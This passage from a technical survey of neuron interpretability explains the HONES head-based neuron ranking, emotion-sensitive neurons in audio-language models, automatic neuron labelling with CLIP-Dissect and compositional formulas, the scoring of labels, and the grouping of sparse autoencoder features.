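In April 2026, Wang and colleagues published a method called HONES (Head-Oriented Neuron Explanation & Steering), which builds on this less compute-intensive estimate. It starts from the attention layers, each of which has several heads that separately determine which tokens they take information from. HONES treats a neuron as important for a task if the neuron's support for the right answer depends on the heads that bring in the relevant information.

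HONES first finds those heads by replacing one head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measuring how much the model's performance on the task falls. This drop is the head's importance, S(h). Wang and colleagues kept the top 30 heads in LLaVA and the top 25 in Qwen2.5-VL, because masking more heads lowered performance only slightly further.

The second step estimates how much each neuron supports the right answer y:

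cᵢ = zᵢ (wᵢ · u)

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the input, and wᵢ is its output vector. The vector u represents the answer and is the sum of the vectors the model uses to score the answer's tokens. For captions, rarer words get more weight in the sum, so "boat" counts for more than "the".

HONES then disturbs the important heads again, one at a time, and records how far each neuron's contribution falls. If cᵢ(h) is the contribution with head h disturbed, the neuron's final score is

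Iᵢ = Σ (S(h) / total S) × average of max(0, cᵢ − cᵢ(h))

where the sum runs over the important heads and the average over the images. The vectors wᵢ and u don't change when a head is disturbed, so cᵢ − cᵢ(h) is just the change in the activation multiplied by wᵢ · u. A neuron needs two things to score well: an activation that depends on the important heads, and an output vector that bears directly on the answer.

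A neuron gets a score of zero if every important head is in a later layer than the neuron, because disturbing a head can't affect earlier layers. Wang and colleagues found their top neurons mainly in layers 10 to 20 and above layer 25, though some of that pattern may come from how the score is calculated.

### HONES against other rankings

The experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four tasks: answering questions, transcribing text inside a blue box, writing captions, and picking the right caption for an image out of 50 candidates. All four tasks used the same 12,000 photographs, and only the instruction changed. Wang and colleagues used 7,000 photographs to find heads and neurons, 2,000 for tuning and 3,000 for testing, with no photograph in more than one set. Without this separation, a ranking can look good by fitting peculiarities of the images it came from.

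This table gives the relative loss of accuracy in question answering after they masked the top 1% of neurons under each ranking.

| Ranking | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.85% | 2.45% |
| On/off entropy | 3.20% | −2.36% |
| Average size of activation | 6.82% | 22.05% |
| Direct contribution to the answer | 7.40% | 9.80% |
| Activation frequency | 11.33% | 5.00% |
| Activation patching in groups | 18.00% | 20.05% |
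| Gradient attribution (QRNCA) | 20.80% | 24.50% |
| HONES | 27.30% | 36.50% |

HONES does the most damage in both models, though its lead over gradient attribution in LLaVA is modest. It is also faster, taking 8.3 seconds per example in LLaVA compared with 46.5 for gradient attribution and 82.4 for patching. Among the simpler scores, frequency does more damage than size in LLaVA, but size does far more in Qwen.

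Masking the HONES neurons reduced performance by an average of 18.38% for LLaVA and 21.91% for Qwen across all four tasks. When Wang and colleagues left out the heads, the average reductions were 5.33% and 8.21%. With randomly chosen heads, they were 6.88% and 11.56%. So most of the advantage comes from disturbing the right heads.

The comparison in the table is uneven, partly because HONES selects neurons by their support for the right answer, which is close to what the test measures, while the activation scores never use the answer. The frequency baseline is also a weak measure of how often a neuron is active. It counts a neuron as active on an example if it is positive at any token, and each image has so many tokens that many neurons probably tie near 100%.

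The entropy baseline computes the entropy of a neuron's on/off pattern across examples and selects the neurons with the highest values, which are those active on about half of the examples. This differs from the entropy score described earlier, so the baseline's poor results don't show whether low entropy across categories is a useful criterion.

On transcription, the reported losses for the frequency, size and entropy rankings are 10.40%, 15.50% and −1.87% in both LLaVA and Qwen. Two different networks are very unlikely to match to the hundredth of a point on all three, so at least one set of figures is probably a mistake.

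### Neurons that several tasks share

HONES selects the top 1% of neurons separately for each of the four tasks. These sets can overlap, so Wang and colleagues divided the neurons into 15 groups, one for each possible combination of tasks, and masked each group separately. Most of the neurons were in the set for only one task. For each task, the table shows which shared group did the most damage when masked, and how it compares with random groups of the same size (averaged over ten draws).

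| Task tested | Most damaging shared group | LLaVA: group / random | Qwen: group / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Questions + retrieval | 10.70% / 0.20% | 26.01% / 1.25% |
| Transcription | Questions + transcription | 9.80% / 0.80% | 12.50% / 1.70% |
| Captioning | Questions + transcription + captioning | 14.30% / −1.10% | 16.12% / 2.25% |
| Caption retrieval | Questions + retrieval | 6.30% / 0.10% | 3.41% / 0.38% |

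The random groups show that masking just any set of that size would not do the same harm. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because it takes the one shared group out of seven that did the most harm when masked, but averages over the random groups. That could matter for Qwen's 3.41% figure on retrieval but hardly for its 26.01% figure on questions.

The groups that caused the most damage when masked all include question answering, which Wang and colleagues describe as a hub. Masking the neurons common to all four tasks did much less damage, at most 3.90% in LLaVA and 5.25% in Qwen. However, the groups differ in size, so masking a small group may do less damage in total even if each of its neurons matters more. Some groups seem to interfere with other tasks. For example, masking the neurons specific to captioning improved transcription by 2.00% in LLaVA and 3.80% in Qwen.

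Which shared group matters most for captioning depends on whether the images contain writing, as every photograph in the dataset does. When Wang and colleagues covered the writing with neutral patches, the damage to captioning from masking the three-task group fell from 14.30% to 4.37% in LLaVA, while the damage from masking the group shared only by questions and captioning rose from 5.00% to 11.00%. The same reversal occurred in Qwen.

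The paper also reports a check on other datasets, with losses of 36.50%, 21.00%, 24.80% and 5.35% for the best shared groups. These four numbers are identical to those for Qwen's complete top-1% sets in the main experiment, so they can't count as independent support without an explanation for the match.

HONES can also strengthen neurons instead of masking them. Wang and colleagues learned a separate scaling factor for each neuron in a task's most damaging shared group. This raised LLaVA's accuracy on questions from 65.2% to 67.3%, while scaling random neurons raised it only to 65.3%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the ranking finds neurons that can improve accuracy when scaled, as well as reduce it when masked.

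### Emotion neurons in models that process speech

The most direct comparison of the firing-rate scores comes from audio-language models, which take speech as input and answer in text. The experiments used no images, so they are evidence about the scores but not about how models represent images. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) used each score to select 0.5% of the neurons for each emotion, then switched those neurons off and measured how well the models recognized that emotion and the others.

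In each cell below, the first number is the change in accuracy on the emotion the neurons were selected for. The second is the average change when the neurons were selected for a different emotion. Both are in percentage points, averaged over three speech datasets.

| Model | Frequency | Entropy | Difference from mean | Margin (ConAct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −7.62 / −7.33 | +1.04 / +0.04 | −13.09 / +0.19 | −13.50 / +1.75 |
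| Kimi-Audio | +0.27 / −0.55 | −0.81 / −0.92 | −13.63 / −1.27 | −11.65 / +0.44 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −34.62 / −35.30 | −6.49 / −1.88 | −15.17 / −1.96 | −14.63 / +0.70 |

In Audio Flamingo 3, the frequency score does the most damage to the chosen emotion, but this doesn't make it the best score, because it damages the other emotions too. The model's accuracy falls from about 54% to about 19%, roughly chance for five options. This is probably because neurons that are active on nearly all speech rank highest for every emotion, so the five "emotion" groups contain mostly the same neurons.

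The two scores that compare emotions with one another do far better than frequency and entropy. The margin has a slight edge in two models and the difference from the mean in the third, so there is little to choose between them. Some of ConAct's clean separation is also due to its design, since no neuron can be in the groups for two emotions. But that alone wouldn't make accuracy fall by 12 to 15 points on the chosen emotion and hardly at all on the rest. Random neurons changed accuracy by about half a point or less. (The random sets weren't matched by layer, though Zhao and colleagues report that matching made little difference in pilot checks.)

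A follow-up from August 2026, *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues), tested whether the selected neurons depend on the language of the recordings. It applied ConAct separately to eight languages in four models. Overlap, measured as the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, was mostly below 0.10, so most pairs of languages had fewer than a fifth of their selected neurons in common. Random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.0025, so the agreement isn't due to chance. Still, analysts working with Polish and Urdu recordings would present largely different "anger neurons" for the same model.

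The full rankings agreed somewhat better than the selected sets, with correlations mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in two models and up to about 0.6 in another. Selecting only the top 0.5% of neurons discards much of this agreement, because a neuron just below the cut-off counts as absent. The effects levelled off after about 50 correctly recognised examples per emotion, so more recordings in the same language didn't help.

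Combining the languages did help. The follow-up standardised the scores within each language and ranked neurons by

average score − 0.3 × (standard deviation of the score across languages)

It then tested the neurons on four further languages. The score was the loss on the chosen emotion minus the average loss from neurons chosen for other emotions. In Kimi-Audio, the set combined across languages scored 19.31 points, compared with 15.02 for the best set from a single language. In MiniCPM-o-4.5 the two were practically equal, at 9.51 and 9.47. Keeping only neurons that every language supported was the least effective way of combining the languages in three of the four models. Raising the penalty for inconsistency well above 0.3 also made the results worse. The benefit seems to come from averaging over varied recordings rather than from requiring the languages to agree.

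Language may not be the cause of the low overlap. Each language came from a single collection of recordings, so a difference between Polish and Urdu could also come from the speakers, microphones or acting. The August study found that whether the emotions were acted or spontaneous mattered at least as much as how closely the languages were related. The study also selected neurons using only examples that the model got right. For fear, MiniCPM-o-4.5 had only 36 such examples, none of them in Arabic or Polish.

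### How many neurons to keep

A score ranks the neurons but doesn't determine how many to keep. Most of these studies keep a fixed fraction, which makes scores easy to compare but requires assuming that every concept needs the same number of neurons. Zhao and colleagues, in the study of cultures, selected 1% of neurons for Brazil and also 1% for several Indian languages pooled together. A fixed fraction also produces a group even if the model has no neurons for the concept, since the top 1% would still contain thousands of neurons.

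A threshold avoids that problem because it can leave a group empty. But using one requires assuming that a score of, say, 0.15 means the same thing for every concept and layer. In the example above, that threshold would select neurons B and C for anger if the score is the difference from the mean, but only C if the score is the margin.

An analyst who uses a sparsity penalty assumes that a few neurons are enough. The size of the group depends on the strength of the penalty, which the analyst sets, so a small group doesn't show that the model uses few neurons. The same applies to the short equations for emotions in CLIP.

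Reporting results for a range of group sizes would help. Zhao and colleagues did this for one model in their January study of speech. As they switched off more neurons, recognition of the chosen emotion fell further, but recognition of other emotions also suffered more. They settled on 0.5% as a compromise between a strong effect and a specific one. This is reasonable, but it means that the size of the group depends on how much side effect researchers are willing to accept.

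### Neurons that can replace each other

Even with a fixed score and a fixed size, the data may not single out one group. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, x₁ = x₂, and a classifier needs 2x₁ to recognise a concept. Any weights that add up to 2 will do equally well, including (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The penalty then has to settle the matter:

- The lasso's penalty |w₁| + |w₂| is 2 in all three cases, so it has no preference.
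- The ridge penalty w₁² + w₂² is 4, 2 and 4, so ridge regression gives both neurons equal weight.
- The elastic net, which uses both penalties, also prefers (1, 1) but can still set the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero.

Real neurons are rarely identical, but when two are very similar, small chance variations in the data can determine which one the lasso keeps. This matters for equations like those for CLIP's emotions. Suppose one neuron is labeled "grumpy" and another with nearly the same activity is labeled "angry". The lasso might keep either one, and the classifier would work just as well, but the reader would get a different account of the concept depending on which it kept.

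Fan and colleagues point out that different sets of neurons can encode the same concept, so there is no single correct answer to test a ranking against. They also show why a classifier's accuracy is a poor test of a ranking. They trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from small sets of neurons in BERT, an older language model. With 100 neurons, the selected sets reached 95% to 98% accuracy, but randomly chosen sets reached 92%. With 30, the random sets still reached 81%.

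An alternative is to choose neurons that several methods select. Among six methods, the difference of means selected neurons that overlapped most with the other methods' selections, with an average overlap of 0.27 compared with 0.02 for random sets. This overlap is somewhat reassuring, but methods that all rely on correlations can also select the same neuron when the model never uses it for the concept.

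The neurons with the largest weights in a classifier may not be the best small group for that classifier. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) compared a linear classifier's own ranking with one from a method that builds a group step by step, each time adding the neuron that helps most given those already in it. For small groups, the linear classifier was more accurate with the neurons ranked highest by the step-by-step method than with those ranked highest by its own weights. A plausible reason is that several similar neurons can all have large weights and fill a short list with the same information. The step-by-step method is less likely to add a neuron similar to one already in the group, because it would help little.

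A group meant as a short explanation needs only one of these copies, but a group used to remove a concept from the model needs all of them, because the model can still use any copy left out. HONES scores each neuron's contribution separately, so two identical neurons with the same output vector get the same score and enter the group together. A lasso fitted to the same activations could keep either one and drop the other.

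## Naming what the neurons respond to

The meaning of a group of neurons depends on how a person or a program named each one. The equation "bored = relaxed + grumpy", for example, shows only the names given to two neurons. If the first neuron actually responds to people lying down, the equation misdescribes boredom even if the regression picked the right neurons.

### Labels for the whole range of activations

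Goh and colleagues turned their blind sorting of pictures for three CLIP neurons into graphs of how the mix of categories changes with the activation. At activation level a, the estimate for category c is

P(c | a) = (sampled pictures near level a that belong to c) / (all sampled pictures near level a)

Hiding the activations matters because many pictures are borderline. Someone who knew that a photograph of a crowd had strongly activated the Trump neuron might be quicker to call it a Trump rally, and the label would then seem more accurate than it is.

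The graphs don't show how many pictures in a category fail to activate the neuron, and that number can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron fires strongly on 1 picture in 1,000, that 90% of those pictures show spiders, and that 1 picture in 200 overall shows a spider. By Bayes' rule, the share of spider pictures that make the neuron fire strongly is 0.9 × 0.001 / 0.005 = 0.18. "Spider" therefore describes the neuron's strong responses well, even though 82% of spider pictures don't produce one.

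Labelling every neuron this way would take far too long, so researchers usually judge a label by the five or ten images that activate the neuron most. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) also examined images that produced weaker activations in two image classifiers. Their labels mostly matched images from the top 0.1% of activations, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things. Colour labels fit these wider ranges better than object labels did. Some mismatch is unavoidable because a single class makes up only 0.1% of ImageNet's validation images, so even a perfect detector for that class must have other images in the rest of its top 1%. Still, a weighted sum of neurons includes their medium activations, which the label may not describe.

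### Describing one neuron with a formula

Mu and Andreas automated the comparison with a dataset that marks, pixel by pixel, where each of 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours appears. They enlarged the neuron's coarse activation map to the size of the picture and measured its overlap with each marked area using intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area.

This invented example uses patches instead of pixels to keep the numbers small. A neuron fires on white tables and on sinks of any colour. The dataset has 60 patches of white table, 140 of other tables, 20 of white sink, 20 of other sinks, and 400 of other white things. The neuron therefore fires on 100 patches.

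| Formula | Patches where it is true | Neuron also on | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 480 | 80 | 500 | 0.16 |
| table | 200 | 60 | 240 | 0.25 |
| sink | 40 | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| table OR sink | 240 | 100 | 240 | 0.42 |
| white AND table | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| (table OR sink) AND white | 80 | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| (white AND table) OR sink | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

Beam search starts from the best single concepts, joins each to every other concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the best results and repeats. If it keeps only one formula at each step, it goes from "sink" to "table OR sink" and ends at "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.80. It misses the perfect formula because it dropped "table" at the first step and so never tried "white AND table". Keeping two formulas at each step would be enough here, and Mu and Andreas kept ten.

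Real neurons fit much less well. In the scene-recognition network, the best single concept had an average IoU of 0.059, and formulas of up to ten concepts raised this to 0.099. Of the 88 neurons that Mu and Andreas judged meaningful, 50 had formulas made of related words. Another 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated although the images had something in common, and 10 had formulas of the form "A but not B".

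*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* measured how often beam search misses the best formula. With 1,198 concepts, there are about 15 billion three-concept formulas, too many to try one by one. The method instead calculates the highest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and discards the partial formula if that IoU is below a score it can already guarantee. The search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

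On a dataset whose concepts can overlap, as "white" and "table" do, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet, all convolutional image classifiers. The best formulas fit only slightly better. Among the ResNet neurons whose formula changed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077. If a neuron and its formula cover the same number of pixels, an IoU of 0.077 means that only about one in seven of the neuron's pixels lies inside the formula's area.

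The formulas changed much more than their fit did. In about three quarters of the ResNet cases, the better formula used different concepts. In others, it connected the same concepts differently, as when "(table OR sink) AND white" became "(white AND table) OR sink" and the IoU rose from 0.036 to 0.040. Some pairs of formulas fit equally well. For example, one neuron had the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that ball pits in dining rooms don't activate it. But the dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same IoU. Guaranteeing the best formula removes search errors, but that formula is still a weak basis for naming a neuron when many formulas fit almost equally badly.

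These formulas describe one neuron by combining concepts, so they are no evidence that the model builds a concept by combining neurons, as in a neuron group. But a neuron's formula does complicate any group the neuron belongs to. If an analyst shortens "(white AND table) OR sink" to "sink", the group's equation will contain "sink" even when white tables activate the neuron.

### Labels from CLIP and from language models

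CLIP-Dissect, the method that Oikarinen and Weng introduced, needs no annotated pixels. It takes a collection of images and a list of words, and uses CLIP to score how well each word fits each image. It then records how strongly each image activates the neuron in question, and picks the word whose scores best match those activations. The default measure of the match is a softened version of

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

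where B is the set of images that activate the neuron most, p(t | B) is the probability, according to CLIP, that word t fits all of them, and p(t) is the average of that probability over the neurons in the layer. The second term penalises words that fit nearly every neuron's images. In the softened version, 100 images count, with slightly less weight for those lower in the ranking.

Researchers can test a naming method on the last layer of an image classifier, because each neuron there stands for a known class. When Oikarinen and Weng used ImageNet's 1,000 class names as the word list, CLIP-Dissect chose the right name for 95.0% of neurons. When they used 20,000 common English words instead, the average similarity between the chosen label and the true name, measured as the cosine between their sentence vectors, fell from 0.97 to 0.53.

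CLIP-Dissect can also name things that none of the images show. Using only CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with no dogs or birds, it identified the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the exact species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified a heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. As a result, a person can't always check a label by looking at the images used to produce it.

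Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so Oikarinen and Weng had two people judge how well the labels for 500 of them matched the ten images that most activated each neuron. The raters judged 65.5% of the labels a good match, counting each "maybe" as half, and gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons. In a larger study with paid online raters, the labels averaged 3.57 out of 5. Randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, so the labels' score partly reflects lenient rating.

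Some neurons need more than one word to describe them. For these, Oikarinen and Weng tried pairs of words, drawn only from the 100 best single words for each neuron. They describe the results as promising but not yet consistent. A pair is less exact than a formula because CLIP receives the two words as one piece of text, so the label doesn't show whether the neuron needs both things together or responds to either.

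*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, a later method that writes its labels instead of choosing them from a list. These labels can be phrases, such as "swimming shark". One model captions the neuron's top images, including crops around the active regions, and GPT-3.5 summarises the captions' common features in five candidate labels. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the method favours the candidate whose pictures activate the neuron most strongly and look most like its original top images. In the paper's study, human raters chose the method's label as the best more than twice as often as that of the strongest competing method.

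### Describing what a CLIP neuron adds to the output

All these labels describe the inputs that activate a neuron. Gandelsman and colleagues instead described what a neuron in CLIP's transformer version contributes to the image vector through later attention layers, which they call its second-order effect. For neuron n and image I, it is a sum over image tokens i and later attention heads h:

effect(n, I) = Σ (activation of n at i × attention from h to i) × (P W_h w_n)

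The first bracket depends on the image. The second is a fixed vector, where w_n is what the neuron writes, W_h is how head h transforms it, and P converts the result into the space that images share with texts. A single direction r_n per neuron, scaled for each image, was enough to approximate the neuron's effect, although different heads could have sent it in different directions. Replacing the effects of all the neurons in a layer with this approximation hardly changed CLIP's accuracy.

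Since r_n lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, one can approximate it with a weighted sum of texts:

r_n ≈ γ₁ text(t₁) + γ₂ text(t₂) + … + γₘ text(tₘ)

A sparse coding algorithm selects the m texts from a large pool. Some of their weights can be negative. For neuron 4, the main texts include "snowy" and "frost". When the pool consists of common words, the main texts for neuron 2914 include "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and an analyst who saw only these would call it a vehicle neuron. When the pool consists of image descriptions written by ChatGPT, they include descriptions of a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a Bullmastiff's neck folds.

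Short lists like these also leave out most of the description. Gandelsman and colleagues tried sums of 4 to 128 texts per neuron and needed about 128 to come close to CLIP's original accuracy. The full equation for a group of three such neurons would have nearly 400 terms.

The descriptions do contain usable information. Gandelsman and colleagues took the 100 neurons that matter most for telling two classes apart, collected words from their descriptions, and used other models to write and draw scenes containing those words. They wanted pictures of one class that CLIP would mistake for the other, such as pictures of dogs that it would classify as deer. On average this worked for 22.7 of 100 pictures, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, it worked for between 5.3 and 8.0 pictures. These rates are low, but they were higher than the rates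 for random neurons in every case.

### Grouping neurons by their labels

Once each neuron has a label, a program can sort neurons into families much as Goh and colleagues did by eye. It converts each label into a sentence vector and groups two neurons if the cosine between their vectors exceeds a threshold, say 0.8. The same procedure works for sparse autoencoder features. If the program also adds any neuron that is close enough to one existing member, a family can come to include neurons with quite different labels. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so two neurons that are each just close enough to a third can be about 74 degrees apart, a cosine of only 0.28.

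Neurons in such a family have similar labels, but they may not work together. In an ImageNet classifier, Oikarinen and Weng compared the labels of neurons in the second-to-last layer with the names of the classes those neurons feed into. Label similarity correlated with the size of the connecting weight, but only at 0.12 across all two million weights and at 0.26 among the 50,000 largest. Similar labels therefore only weakly predict how strongly neurons are connected.

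Gandelsman and colleagues grouped neurons without labeling them, based on how closely r_n aligns with the text vector for a class. They averaged the activation maps of the top 200 neurons to separate the object from its background. This classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for an earlier method of theirs that used attention heads.

When neurons are grouped by label, errors in the labels carry over into the groups. Oikarinen and Weng report that CLIP-Dissect labelled one early-layer neuron "zebra" when it probably just detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "snorkeling" to several neurons that another labelling method described in terms of green or blue objects. Grouping by label would turn these into a family about water sports, and would put the "zebra" neuron with animals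 instead of with the neuron labelled "stripes". A larger family wouldn't expose the mistake, because its neurons share the same error and their labels therefore seem to agree.

If 65.5% of labels are good and the errors are independent, all three labels will be good in only 28% (0.655³) of three-neuron groups. Analysts may do better if they use Oikarinen and Weng's score to select neurons that are easy to name. The neurons above their cut-off had an average rating of 0.75, which would raise the figure to 42%.

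### Scoring the labels

Human ratings of top images are slow and cover only part of a neuron's range. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) proposed an automatic test of a neuron's label. An image generator makes pictures of the label, and the test compares the neuron's responses to these pictures with its responses to a control set of ordinary photographs. One score, the AUC, is the share of all pairings of a generated image with a control image in which the generated image activates the neuron more. It is about 0.5 for a useless label and 1 for a perfect one. The other score, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the average activation on generated images minus the average on control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

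Kopf and colleagues first tried the test on last-layer neurons with known classes. True labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 across four classifiers, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels. They then scored labels for 50 hidden neurons in each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. Labels from MILAN, a model trained to imitate human descriptions of neurons, scored between 0.44 and 0.65, partly because some, such as "white areas", are hard to draw. Scores were generally lower for earlier layers.

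However, a true label is easy to tell from a random one, because under almost any scoring rule a "coffee mug" neuron will respond more to coffee mugs than to submarines. Labels that are slightly too broad or too narrow are harder to catch, and Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) designed two checks for them in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Their example uses six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires for pets.

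| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first share can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". IoU is highest only for the correct label.

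To test scoring measures on real neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues took each neuron's best label and changed which inputs were marked as matching it. One check randomly removes half of the matching inputs, making the label too narrow. The other adds random inputs until there are twice as many, making the label too broad. A measure passes if the score falls for more than 90% of neurons in both checks, and also in simulations with ideal neurons. Only five of the 18 measures clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. This table shows how often the score fell for some of the measures.

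| Measure | Label made too narrow | Label made too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top images that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| AUC as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

People who rate labels against a neuron's top images, as CLIP-Dissect's raters did, are in effect measuring the first row. Making a label broader can never lower this score. Blind labelling has the same weakness if labellers look only at the top of the graph. For example, nearly all the pictures that most strongly activate CLIP's Trump neuron relate to Trump, but at least as many relate to politics. The rest of the graph helps because it shows how strongly pictures of other politicians activate the neuron.

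CoSy has the opposite bias. Suppose a neuron responds to all dogs and its label is "black dog". Every generated picture shows a black dog and activates the neuron, so the label scores about as well as "dog" would. The generator never produces a brown dog, which would also activate the neuron and show that the label is too narrow. Describe-and-Dissect uses generated pictures to choose among its candidate labels, so it may also favor narrow ones.

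Oikarinen and colleagues then checked which measures rank correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known concepts. Correlation did best, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for the share of top images that fit the label. Correlation probably beats IoU because it uses the full range of activations instead of only on and off. Cosine similarity scored 0.87, although it had done badly when CLIP-Dissect used it to choose labels. According to the 2025 study, it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

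Correlation also lost its advantage when half of the sample came from the neuron's top images, a common way to reduce labelling, because the sample then contained too few ordinary images to show that a label was too broad. Scoring the name "success" for CLIP's neuron properly would therefore require a random sample of images, most of which barely activate the neuron, and someone to judge which of them show success.

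## Grouping learned features and directions instead of neurons

No short label fits a neuron that responds to both cars and cat heads, so better scoring can only show that its label is wrong. Many researchers therefore group other units instead. Some train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and group its features, while others represent a concept by one or more directions. Either approach could capture a concept such as San Francisco, for which OpenAI's staff found no neuron in CLIP. But researchers still have to choose which data to learn the features or directions from, and often which of them belong together.

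### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations x into a longer list a, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

a = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

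‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activation, and the analyst sets its strength λ. A common variant, Top-K, keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

Here is an invented example with two neurons. Pictures of dogs give the activations (3, 0), cars give (0, 4) and pianos give (3, 4). Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first responds to dogs and pianos and the second to cars and pianos. Suppose an autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations for a piano exactly in two ways:

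- 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a total activation of 7
- 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total activation of 5

The second has a lower penalty, so the autoencoder learns a separate feature for pianos. However, if a picture of a dog in a car also gives (3, 4), the autoencoder will represent it as a piano, because the activations are the same and the penalty is lower with fewer active features.

There is evidence that learned features are more selective than neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) scored each neuron and learned feature by how similar the images that activate it are, according to a separate image model. Features learned from CLIP scored higher than CLIP's neurons. This score favours units whose images look alike, so it may undervalue a unit that responds to both photographs of spiders and the written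 word "spider".

Analysts still need to group features even when each one is selective. A wider autoencoder may split a "dog" feature into features for different breeds. A general feature may also not activate when a more specific one does, much as CLIP's United States neuron mostly doesn't fire for the names of American cities. An analyst studying "dog" then has to collect both the general and the breed-specific features.

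### Clustering features by their labels

One way to group learned features is by label. In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Top-K autoencoder on the image tokens at layer 8 of two generative models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They discarded features active on too few images. For each remaining feature, they found the image patches that activated it most and used an outside model to write a short label describing what the patches had in common. They then clustered the labels by similarity into 64 groups, such as "Human" and "Apparel".

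Much of this procedure is up to the analyst. Training finds the features, but Yan and colleagues chose the layer, the number of features, the number active at once, the cut-off for rare ones, the labelling model and the number of groups. With fewer groups, people and their clothes might have ended up in the same one. As with any grouping by label, the features in a group may not act together, and the labels may be too broad.

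NeuronEye uses the groups to change how the model answers. A small network, trained on another language model's judgements of relevance, selects the groups relevant to a question. For each selected group, NeuronEye adds up the activations of the group's features at each patch and feeds the group's content back into the patches with the highest totals. At layer 20, NeuronEye also weakens the directions along which the image tokens vary most.

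With these changes, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial judgement, rose from 78.5% to 81.6%, including a gain of 9.5 points on judging distance. LLaVA gained 12.1 points on spatial relations but lost 8.3 on counting and 3.3 on depth. The gains suggest that the features contain useful information. They are weaker evidence for the 64 groups, because Yan and colleagues also trained the parts that select groups and feed their content back, and these parts might help with a different grouping too. Repeating the test with features assigned to groups at random would show how much the labels contribute.

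### Grouping features by the inputs they share

Features can also form a group because the same inputs activate them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. (They call an autoencoder's features "neurons".) If N₁ is the set of inputs that activate feature 1, and so on, then a group of features picks out the inputs that activate all of them:

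θ = N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ N₃ ∩ …

Suppose one feature responds to tigers and cars, and another responds to tigers and zebras. Neither is specific to tigers, but only tigers activate both. A group of features can therefore represent a concept that none of them represents alone.

The paper proves when this is possible for autoencoders that use ReLU without Top-K. Each feature is then active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. A group is active where several such regions overlap, and this overlap is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let C be the inputs that belong to a concept, D all the other inputs in the data, and Conv the smallest convex region around a set. Leaving aside some details about boundary points:

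- One feature can separate C from D only if Conv(C) and Conv(D) don't overlap.
- A group can separate them only if Conv(C) contains no point of D.

A cluster of tiger pictures surrounded by pictures of other animals fails the first condition but can meet the second, because several boundaries together can enclose it. If the tiger pictures instead form a ring around the others, no group of features, however large, can separate them.

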